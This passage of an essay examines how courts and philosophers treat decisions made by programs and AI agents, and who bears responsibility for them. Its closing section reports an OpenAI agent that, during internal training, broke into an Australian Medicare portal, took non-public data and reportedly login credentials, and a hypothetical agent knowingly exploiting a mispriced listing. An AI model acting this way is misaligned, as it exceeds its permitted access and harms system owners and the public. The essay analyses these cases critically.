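The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. Parliament could already get around the problem by passing laws that let computer programs make certain decisions on an official's behalf. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 such provisions across 11 federal agencies. Kerr gave the example of a law on registering business names, under which a program's decision is treated as the agency's. These laws give a program's output the same legal force as an official's decision, without requiring anyone to believe that the program thinks.

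A much larger failure of automation soon overshadowed Pintarich's case. Under the robodebt scheme, the government calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income over the year, which produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. In November 2019 the Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared one woman's debt invalid because averaged income could not show that she owed the money. The court could reach that conclusion without a theory of machine decisions.

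A royal commission on robodebt recommended in 2023 that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and the government consulted on one in late 2024. Parliament also amended the Privacy Act that year. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the act must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make for them, or substantially help to make, using personal information. The amendment is worded as if a program can make a decision. This raises little difficulty because the law only requires organisations to tell people about the practice, whereas the judges in Pintarich's case had to settle whether a public power had been used.

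### Ten Bitcoin for one Ether

Contract law has to deal with programs that make bargains without their owners knowing at the time. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine, which also placed most of the orders that kept trading going there. In April 2017 Quoine failed to make necessary changes to its systems, and the exchange ran short of orders. The exchange's software then classed two customers who traded with borrowed funds as unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency Ether for them at the best price on offer.

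The offers it found came from B2C2, another trading company. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written a fallback price into the company's program in case the exchange ever ran out of orders. The price was 10 Bitcoin for 1 Ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 Bitcoin for 309 Ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 Bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

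Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. For example, a customer who realises that a shop has accidentally priced a $4,000 printer at $40 can't hold the shop to the price. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge was relevant, and at what time.

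Four of the five judges considered what the programmer knew, because B2C2's program was deterministic. They said such a program always gives the same output for the same input and can't develop its own responses to changing conditions. The trial judge, quoted in SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen* (2019), had made a similar point. He compared trading programs to assembly-line robots and kitchen blenders, and said that they "have no mind of their own". The relevant knowledge is that of the person who switches the machine on in the case of a blender, but that of the programmer in the case of trading software.

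The majority asked whether, at any time between writing the program and the trades, Boonen knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and meant to exploit that. The test didn't require him to have foreseen this particular breakdown. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in freak conditions. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them.

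Judge Mance, dissenting, called computers "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. That was easy to answer here, because Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance objected that the majority judged a bargain by what a programmer had in mind months earlier and ignored the circumstances in which the programs made it. He would have let Quoine undo the trades, particularly as no third party stood to lose.

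### What "deterministic" leaves out

The court's description of a deterministic program combines repeatable output with behavior that a programmer wrote, but a program can have one property without the other. A language model with fixed parameters should give the same output for the same input if its developers turn off the random choice of words, but nobody wrote its responses. A trading program that adds a random cent to every price isn't deterministic, but its programmer knows everything important about it. Boonen's state of mind was relevant because he had written the price of 10 Bitcoin himself and could explain why. The majority's rule therefore fits hand-coded policies well, even if they include some randomness, but fits learned policies badly even when they are perfectly repeatable.

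Suppose a thermostat's programmer adds a line that orders 500 litres of heating oil whenever the tank is nearly empty, and the supplier mistakenly lists the oil at 1 cent a litre instead of €1. The programmer wrote the line to keep the flat warm, not to exploit typing errors, so on the majority's approach the contract probably stands. Mance would let the supplier out of it, because anyone who saw the price would know it was a mistake.

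Suppose the owner tells a language-model agent to buy oil cheaply. The agent finds the same price, writes in its log that this is probably a typing error, and orders 5,000 litres before the supplier can correct it. Its developers never thought about heating oil, and its owner is asleep. If only people's knowledge counts, nobody knew about the mistake. Yet the log records the kind of knowledge that would make the contract void if a human buyer had it.

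The trial judge in Quoine's case expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". A court could adopt a different rule, for instance by treating what the agent wrote in its log as known to the owner. Mance's test is better suited to learned policies because it would protect the supplier without requiring the court to find a mind in the program. Its disadvantage is that traders who leave programs running overnight might not know until morning which contracts would survive. The majority stressed that these traders had chosen to deal this way and hadn't bargained for a chance to review the results.

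### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented, but even then she can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

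SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score after a lender refused her a loan. The agency outlined its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in choosing whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If the lender alone made the decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because the lender hadn't calculated it.

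In February 2025 the same court ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data. Showing her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the agency claims the details are trade secrets, it must disclose them to a regulator or court, which then weighs its interests against the customer's.

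Whether this rule applies depends on how a decision affects the person. A plain thermostat falls outside it because it processes a room's temperature and usually no personal data. But suppose a landlord adds one line to the heating controls that caps the temperature at 16°C if a tenant misses two rent payments. The controls now use the tenant's payment record to limit her heating. That could well be an automated decision under Article 22, even though the controller has only two outputs and has learned nothing.

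Whether Article 22 applies to a language-model agent depends on the agent's job. An agent that tidies up a company's servers may do a lot of damage without making a decision about a person in the article's sense, but one that rejects job applicants without human involvement almost certainly makes such a decision. After the SCHUFA ruling, a company can't avoid the rule just by having the agent make recommendations if a manager approves practically all of them without checking them.

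In Pintarich's case, the Australian judges held that a letter that looked like a decision wasn't one, because nobody had thought about it. The European judges, by contrast, held that a number could be a decision because of what happened next, even though its maker didn't regard it as one. A mental-process test would make no sense in Article 22, which exists to protect people from decisions that no person has properly considered.

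### What counts as an AI system

To fall under the EU's AI Act, software must be an "AI system", but it doesn't have to make decisions. The definition lists "decisions" as one possible output, along with predictions, content and recommendations. The crucial condition is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It must also have some autonomy, and it may or may not adapt after release.

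The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that "infers" mainly concerns how people build the system. Working out an output from an input is not enough, since even a thermostat does that. A system built with machine learning infers how to produce its outputs. Systems that reason from knowledge that experts have encoded, such as early programs for medical diagnosis, can also qualify. But the act excludes software that carries out operations automatically using rules that people alone have defined.

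A plain thermostat is therefore not an AI system, however much it might harm a frail tenant. A language-model agent clearly is one, since the guidelines use language models as an example of one kind of machine learning. The learning condition even seems to separate the two identical heating programs, one trained and one written by hand, that switch on at five in the morning. Dretske would have approved of drawing the line at learning, but regulators draw it there for a different reason. According to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, one reason for the law is that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment in hiring or public benefits hard to detect. Nobody would have that difficulty with either heating program, since each is only two lines long.

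The guidelines deal with this partly by excluding some systems that infer only in a narrow way, because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. The trained two-line program might fall outside the act for that reason. The other exclusions cover basic data processing, simple forecasts based on averages, and programs that use classical rules of thumb, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by hand-written criteria. The chess computers that Dennett thought too complex for their own designers to predict would probably be excluded, so opacity alone doesn't determine whether the act covers a system either.

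These boundaries are hard to apply. The guidelines list search and optimisation among the methods that can make something an AI system, yet they exclude a chess program that searches. They also exclude systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression". Logistic regression is a standard technique for credit scoring, which the AI Act lists as a high-risk use. A lender could try to argue that its scoring system falls outside the act, although the scores would still be automated decisions under the GDPR. The European Commission says the guidelines aren't binding, that nobody should apply the definition mechanically, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

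The first round of amendments to the AI Act left the definition of an AI system unchanged, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. They postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

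Being an AI system brings few obligations by itself. The strictest requirements depend on what people use the system for, so effects on people also matter in this law, but only once the software meets the definition.

### One refusal under different rules

Suppose a city uses a language-model agent to handle requests for winter heating grants. On a Sunday night it refuses a frail tenant's request, and no official looks at the case. It also orders electric heaters for another tenant from a supplier whose website lists an obviously wrong price. If all four bodies of law applied in this city, they would treat the agent in different ways.

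| Law | What the rule looks for | Plain thermostat | The city's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative law (*Pintarich* majority) | An official's mental process, outwardly expressed | No decision | No decision, unless a statute makes its output count |
| Contract (*Quoine* majority) | The programmer's knowledge, if the program is deterministic | Ask the programmer | Unsettled |
| Data protection (SCHUFA) | A significant effect on a person, without real human involvement | Normally outside the rule | Probably an automated decision |
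| EU AI Act | Inference, mainly in how people built the system | Not an AI system | An AI system |

The tenant could consistently say both that the city hasn't yet decided her request and that she has been subject to an automated decision. The first claim means that no official has lawfully used the power to refuse her a grant. The second means that a machine's output has affected her seriously enough to give her a right to challenge it. In contract law, courts need to ask who knew the price was wrong, because they have to protect the heater supplier from sharp practice while letting other traders rely on their bargains. The AI Act has to identify risky software before anyone gets hurt, so its classification can't depend on what the agent does on a particular night.

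Legislators can also avoid the question of whether a machine decided. California's AB 316 barred defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, and the EU's product liability directive made software a product.

Each test serves a purpose, so moving it to another area of law can produce strange results. Kerr's complaint about the refugee case was partly that it dealt with when a conclusion became final, which made it a poor guide to whether an unread letter counted as a decision. Citing the AI Act as evidence that machines make moral choices would be just as much of a mistake. The Act lists "decisions" among the possible outputs so that it covers enough software, and that coverage doesn't depend on whether any of the software understands what it is doing.

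## Who answers for what a controller does

The law can make a carmaker pay for a crash, or a credit agency explain a score, without proof that any particular person did wrong. Blame is harder to assign, because only someone who deserves it should be blamed. Some philosophers argue that learning machines cause harms for which nobody deserves blame.

### An executive waits for a lift

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave this problem its name. The argument runs roughly as follows:

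1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.
4. Society can't do without such machines, because simpler ones can't handle jobs such as traffic control or medical diagnosis.

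Matthias concludes that a growing number of harms will have no culprit.

Ordinary machines don't cause this difficulty, because their operators know what to expect. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. For more complicated machines, the manual transfers control to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps changing its own rules.

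One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts in an office tower that learn from the building's traffic. A lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lifts learn by trial and error, so they have to make mistakes in order to improve. A programmer who writes code line by line can find and fix an error, whereas someone who trains a neural network can only test it from outside, and the tests go out of date if it keeps learning. (That was true in 2004, but researchers can now trace some of what a network computes.)

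Another example fits the argument less well. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas almost never misses a cancer, because its programmer accepted more false alarms in exchange. Nobody could have predicted that it would misdiagnose a particular healthy woman. But the programmer chose the trade-off, much as an engineer chooses how heavily a car should weigh harm to its passenger, and ought to be able to defend that choice.

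### Sparrow's weapons

Matthias leaves aside whether a machine could take the blame, because the gap concerns people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow took up that question in 2007, in a paper about weapons that choose their own targets. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm 2017) describes how Sparrow rules out each candidate for blame if such a weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. The weapon's programmers could not fully predict or control its actions, and the commanding officer's orders did not determine them. Sparrow thinks the weapon acted for its own reasons, but that it makes no sense to punish it or hold it responsible because it can't suffer.

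Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for its crimes. Matthias sees much the same gap in responsibility but thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic.

The step about punishment is doubtful, because a war criminal who dies before his trial can't be punished but is still to blame. A better reason not to blame the weapon is that it may not understand why killing prisoners is wrong. But in that case it is hard to see why its involvement should excuse anyone else. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, point out that Sparrow's machine is not competent enough to be responsible, yet is competent enough to relieve its developers and commanders of responsibility. The same reasoning would excuse the owner of a tiger that mauls someone, since a tiger acts on its own goals and can't be guilty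 of a crime.

Sparrow himself compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently without being fully responsible. An officer who arms a ten-year-old doesn't control whom the child shoots, and most people would blame the officer more because of that.

### Blame for a known risk

Nyholm challenges the idea that unpredictability excuses people. If you choose to use a device that you know is dangerous and random, you can be responsible for the harm it does even if you couldn't have predicted it. For example, if the thermostat with an encrypted set point sets the temperature to 15°C one night and a tenant suffers from the cold, the maker can't avoid responsibility by saying that nobody without the key could have predicted the setting.

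Matthias comes close to admitting this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He treats this as a separate matter, partly because there may have been no safer system to sell. But the lack of a safer system at most justifies taking the risk, and somebody still has to judge whether the lifts are worth it.

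Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge, because it can't guarantee that a machine won't err. That standard is too high. Suppose the makers know that one call in 10,000 will leave someone stranded for half an hour, and the building's lifts answer 5,000 calls a day. They can expect this every other day. They don't know who will be waiting, but they know enough to add a hand-written rule that sends the nearest lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. That rule would limit the harm without requiring anyone to predict what the lifts will learn.

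Defenders of the gap can reasonably reply that responsibility for taking a risk differs from responsibility for how it turns out. Suppose two officers release identical weapons in identical circumstances, and one weapon destroys an empty depot while the other kills prisoners. If the officers took the same risk, it seems unfair to call only one of them a war criminal. Nyholm reports that the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reason this way about automated cars. An owner whose car hits someone has done nothing that other owners haven't, so they propose that all owners share the cost through compulsory insurance or a tax. Nyholm thinks this might not satisfy everyone, because people who have lost someone often want to see an individual punished. The philosopher John Danaher calls the lack of anyone suitable to punish a "retribution gap".

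This reply shows that a risk-taker may not deserve blame for the full outcome, but it applies just as well when no machine is involved. Two drivers may glance at their phones for the same three seconds, and only one of them hits a child. Learning machines only make such cases more common.

Sometimes the risk was reasonable and nobody deserves blame. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars with a 20-minute signal delay and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. We call that an accident and share the cost. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a Cambridge chapter, argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Matthias would presumably answer that the lift's behaviour isn't an accident like the sandstorm, because the lift chose where to go. Nyholm thinks the gap argument works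 only if the machine is an autonomous agent in some substantial sense. The dispute about blame therefore depends partly on what we mean when we say a machine decided.

### Supervisors and delegates

Nyholm accepts that automated cars are agents but denies that they act alone. He sorts agents by what they can do. A robot that finds objects and drops them in a bucket pursues a goal within a narrow domain. A more advanced agent also follows rules, and may work under a supervisor who can stop it. Only a "responsible agent", in Nyholm's terms, can understand criticism of its conduct and respond by defending itself or changing. An automated car pursues goals and follows rules while people start, supervise and manage what it does. Nyholm thinks we should treat this as a collaboration in which the people are in charge, and look among them for who is responsible.

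Nyholm contrasts two crashes from 2016. In February, one of Google's test cars hit a bus in California, and Google said it bore some of the responsibility. In May, a man died when his Tesla, in Autopilot mode, hit a truck that its sensors had missed. Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". But it also promised to improve the sensors, which the customer had never controlled. On his approach, a company that monitors and updates its cars takes part in the driving.

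Supervision can fail even when someone has the authority to intervene. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), an encyclopedia entry, recounts how the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Their captains didn't object, because they thought the sophisticated tracking system on the *Vincennes* gave its crew information they lacked.

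Some harms also happen when everyone has supervised the machine sensibly. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) imagines a very good care home with robots that help residents to stand up. The makers developed the robots with specialists, and they adapt their pressure and speed to each person. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

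Porter accepts that the people involved lacked control and knowledge at that moment, but argues that responsibility traces back to their decision to delegate. Tom's injury is attributable to whoever put the robot to work in the home, and to the people who designed, constrained and approved it for that purpose. This makes it fair to assess their conduct. They also deserve blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out when they assessed the risk, or if the robot's purpose didn't justify exposing Tom to that risk.

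The manager may have a good defence, because the robots help residents and spare staff exhausting work. A defender of the gap could say that Porter has conceded the point, since Tom is in severe pain and possibly nobody is to blame. But Tom is much better off than he would be if the injury had nothing to do with anyone. The manager can't dismiss the injury as the robot's doing, and has to justify using the robots at all and decide whether to keep them.

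When a manager delegates to a human nurse, the nurse shares the responsibility. Porter thinks today's machines can't share responsibility, but a future machine might bear a small part of it if it learned to care about others for their own sake.

### Four gaps instead of one

Tom might want several things besides someone to blame. He might want to know what happened, or to be sure that somebody is working to prevent it from happening again. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that talk of a single gap runs such demands together. They distinguish four:

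| Gap | What goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | An avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their actions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's system |
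| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm and act on it | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits |

They also deny that learning is the only cause. Large organisations already had the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible for what. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that could not learn. It massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she ignored them and failed to notice that the machine was about to overdose a patient. The investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any single person.

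Joseph Pintarich's tax letter, which the officer responsible couldn't fully explain, is a small example of a public accountability gap that involved no learning.

Separating the gaps makes it easier to see which ones a remedy leaves open. Tom could get compensation under strict liability without learning why the robot hurt him. Better methods for reading neural networks might help the doctor explain her diagnosis, but they would not make an indifferent engineer care about safety. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "solutionism" to expect a technical or legal fix to solve the whole problem. They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the people, institutions and machines together so that the whole system responds to the relevant human reasons and capacities.

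Matthias could fairly object that he was writing about culpability, and that some of the other gaps aren't gaps in the same sense. An engineer who ignores safety neglects a duty, so there is somebody to blame. But such neglect often comes before the cases that interest Matthias. If nobody asked how the robot would respond to a noisy lawnmower, the claim that nobody could have foreseen its response may only mean that nobody tried to.

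### Being responsible and holding responsible

Oimann and Tollon (2025) think the debate has made little progress because it repeats an older one, and they call it "old wine in new bottles". Philosophers once generally assumed that certain facts, such as whether a person had free will, settle whether she is responsible, and that we should hold her responsible accordingly. In 1962 Peter Strawson reversed this order, arguing that our practice of responding to each other with resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes makes people responsible.

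Oimann and Tollon sort recent authors by which view they assume. Sparrow and the political theorist Heather Roff start from capacities such as control and autonomy, find that nobody involved has the right ones, and conclude that there is a responsibility gap. Others start from the same kind of capacities but think people do have them. A third group starts from our practices, which can change, and sees no gap. Oimann and Tollon found no one who started from practices and concluded that there is a gap.

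This explains why evidence that persuades one side may not persuade the other. Most participants in several experiments were comfortable blaming a machine. Someone who starts from practices could treat that as evidence of how the concept of responsibility applies to machines, while Sparrow could say that the participants were mistaken. Both views have problems. Toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people started to blame them, so defenders of the practice view usually add that a response must also be fitting. They are likely to return to control and knowledge when they have to explain what makes it fitting to blame a lift or a weapon.

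Oimann and Tollon's diagnosis clarifies the disagreement over whether the gap exists, but they take no position on it. A care home manager has to act before philosophers settle it. On either view, she can ask whether the practice of blaming people for what machines do has gone wrong in a particular case.

### The moral crumple zone

Such a practice can make it too easy to blame someone. The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

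Porter gives an example of how this could happen. Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in her self-driving car when a child runs into the road. Striped shadows from the trees delay the sensors. The car then asks Jacinta to take over, but she has too little time, and it hits and injures the child. Suppose she had three seconds and someone in her position needs eight. The manual may call her the driver for those three seconds, but she could not have saved the child. She is answerable for choosing to travel in the car, but not for failing to take over. The people who decided when the car would ask for help have more to explain than she does.

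Responsibility is less clear-cut in the 2018 Tempe crash, in which a car driven by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg while a test driver sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the driver was looking at her phone and would probably have had time to avoid the crash, or make it less severe, if she had been watching the road. But the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact and failed to settle on what she was. Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. The board also criticised the company's safety procedures and its failure to address how easily people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

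Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly responsible, since watching the road was her job and she could have braked. The case still fits Elish's idea because only the person closest to the crash faced criminal charges, even though other people had made her attention the last safeguard and had good reason to expect it to lapse.

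Ordinary people may not make the same mistake, since participants in the workplace experiments usually blamed the robot when a person was only monitoring it. Moral crumple zones may result more from how companies write their manuals and how prosecutors choose whom to charge.

### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, with nobody at the machine. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026), the agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. It couldn't find the figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance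 system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says the agent took no individual patient records.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that this happened during internal training and evaluation. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing billions of past runs. The company waited another 29 days before telling Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

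Five questions help divide the responsibility. The answers in this case are unusually one-sided, so the table also shows how they might change if a university researcher had hired the same agent for the same task.

| Question | The actual breach | If a university had hired the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | OpenAI | The researcher |
| Who left the means open? | OpenAI | The researcher, within limits set by OpenAI |
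| Who trained the policy? | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who could inspect it? | OpenAI | OpenAI, though the researcher could perhaps read a log of its actions |
| Who could stop it? | OpenAI, if someone had been watching | The researcher or OpenAI |

OpenAI is made up of many people, so the problem of many hands remains inside the company. The person who wrote a harmless question about skin medicines may never have met the people who decided what the agent could access. Services Australia also played a part by running a portal with a weakness. A public agency should protect its systems, but failing to do so doesn't make it responsible for the break-in in the way an intruder would be.

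Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the breaches accidental. This may well be true of the people at OpenAI, since there is no sign that any of them wanted the agent to break in. But it is misleading as a description of what the agent did, because the agent tried one source, failed, and then found a way into the portal to serve its goal.

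*If the test is discretion*, there is a good case that the agent decided how to get the figures, because its instructions specified a result and left the method open. A human researcher with the same task would have understood that breaking in was out of the question, but the agent did not treat that limit as binding. OpenAI bears more responsibility under this test because it gave the agent so much discretion without enforcing the limit, just as arming a child adds to an officer's responsibility. In the university's case, the researcher would share some of the responsibility if she had told the agent to get the figures at any cost, but very little if she had asked an ordinary question and relied on the product's safeguards.

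*If the test is learning*, we look to the people who trained the agent. An engineer who wrote a line telling it to break into websites would have intended the intrusion. But the behaviour presumably came from training, so the charge against the company is closer to carelessness. Matthias would see the start of a responsibility gap here, but his own account of trial and error suggests there isn't one, because if a learner has to make mistakes, the people who train it should choose a place where those mistakes can't hurt anyone. On this test, OpenAI would keep most of the responsibility even if it hired the agent out, because the researcher didn't train it.

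*If the test is opacity*, the answer depends on the date and on who is asking. In June apparently nobody knew what the agent had done. By August OpenAI's security team knew, but Services Australia still did not. Whether the agent decided something in June can't depend on whether somebody later read the records. Opacity does help identify a different fault, the failure to look sooner and to tell the people affected. In his testimony Kwon apologised for how OpenAI had handled its responsibilities and promised immediate notice of future breaches and more monitoring during training.

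Outsiders still had to rely on OpenAI for much of what they knew, and the accounts didn't entirely agree. OpenAI's September email to Services Australia said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but Stanciuc reports that the agent stole login credentials. OpenAI sent the email to an address for tips from the public, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. The agent's training and discretion don't explain any of these delays. People at OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks without reporting it, though they could have done so at any time.
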